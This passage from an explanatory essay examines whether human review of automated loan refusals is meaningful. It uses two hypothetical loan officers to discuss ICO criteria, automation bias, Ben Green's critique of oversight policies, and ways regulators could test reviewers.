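A log that records only "refused, score 38" and a name would not distinguish the two, but Dana's note about the repayments or a record of the documents she opened would. A bank could get the same proof at little cost by using the form that has the store's clerks attach their evidence.

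Dana's work could still fail the tests. If her manager reversed every approval below 45, she would have no real authority. If she saw the file only after the bank had sent the refusal, her review would be an intervention after an automated decision. And if she spent 15 minutes reading but did not know what the score measured, the bank would struggle to meet the ICO's training requirement.

Even when the law treats the decision as the reviewer's own, these rules place the duties on the bank, the credit agency or the system's developer, and Carl and Dana personally owe the applicant nothing. Inside the bank, Carl may still take the blame that Elish describes.

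If Dana examines the file, the applicant loses the special right to contest an automated decision, because Dana's review is assumed to have protected the applicant. This gives banks a reason to describe every review as meaningful. At the labour rate assumed for the store, $30 an hour, Dana's review costs $7.50 and Carl's costs about 17 cents, so a bank with 100 refusals a day would save over $700 daily if it could use reviews like Carl's and present them as reviews like Dana's.

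### Do the rules ask for something people can't do?

Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the online bail experiment, disputes the law's assumption about Dana. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government software and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

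Green's alternative is to examine the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the proposal. An agency would first have to justify using the system and evaluate it, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. He also wants evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works before an agency relies on it.

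Spatola similarly criticises current American policy, which he thinks may confuse human presence with human judgement. He cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who find the legal line between automated and human decisions too simple because automation bias can distort a formally human process. The ICO's case of the red candidates partly addresses this problem, since the regulator looked at what the manager did rather than who clicked.

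The main reply to Green is that such rules give people legal grounds to demand better conditions. Carl can tell his manager that his refusals count as automated under the ICO's criteria because he handles 90 files a day, and that the bank must therefore give him more time or provide the safeguards for automated decisions. A staff representative can use Article 26 in the same way once it applies.

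This reply is convincing only if someone checks, and Carl risks his job by raising the matter. It also covers only part of Green's objection. The ICO's criteria describe the reviewer's powers, training and attention to the relevant data, but none requires a bank to show that she catches mistakes. Like Anthropic's testers, who were free to refuse the dangerous command, a trained loan officer could have full authority and still accept nearly every wrong score.

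Regulators could close some of this gap by asking for reviewers' results on planted cases as well as their job description. A bank whose reviewers corrected two of 50 deliberately wrong scores would struggle to argue that their involvement was meaningful. The tests would not settle every dispute, since a reviewer who does well on average might still have accepted the disputed score without checking it.

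A bank can also avoid part of the argument by giving every refused applicant an explanation and a way to contest the refusal, whether or not a human signed it. Only applicants who object would contest, so this should cost far less than reviewing everyone twice. It would have helped an applicant whose low score came from someone else's phone bill, even if her file had gone to Carl.
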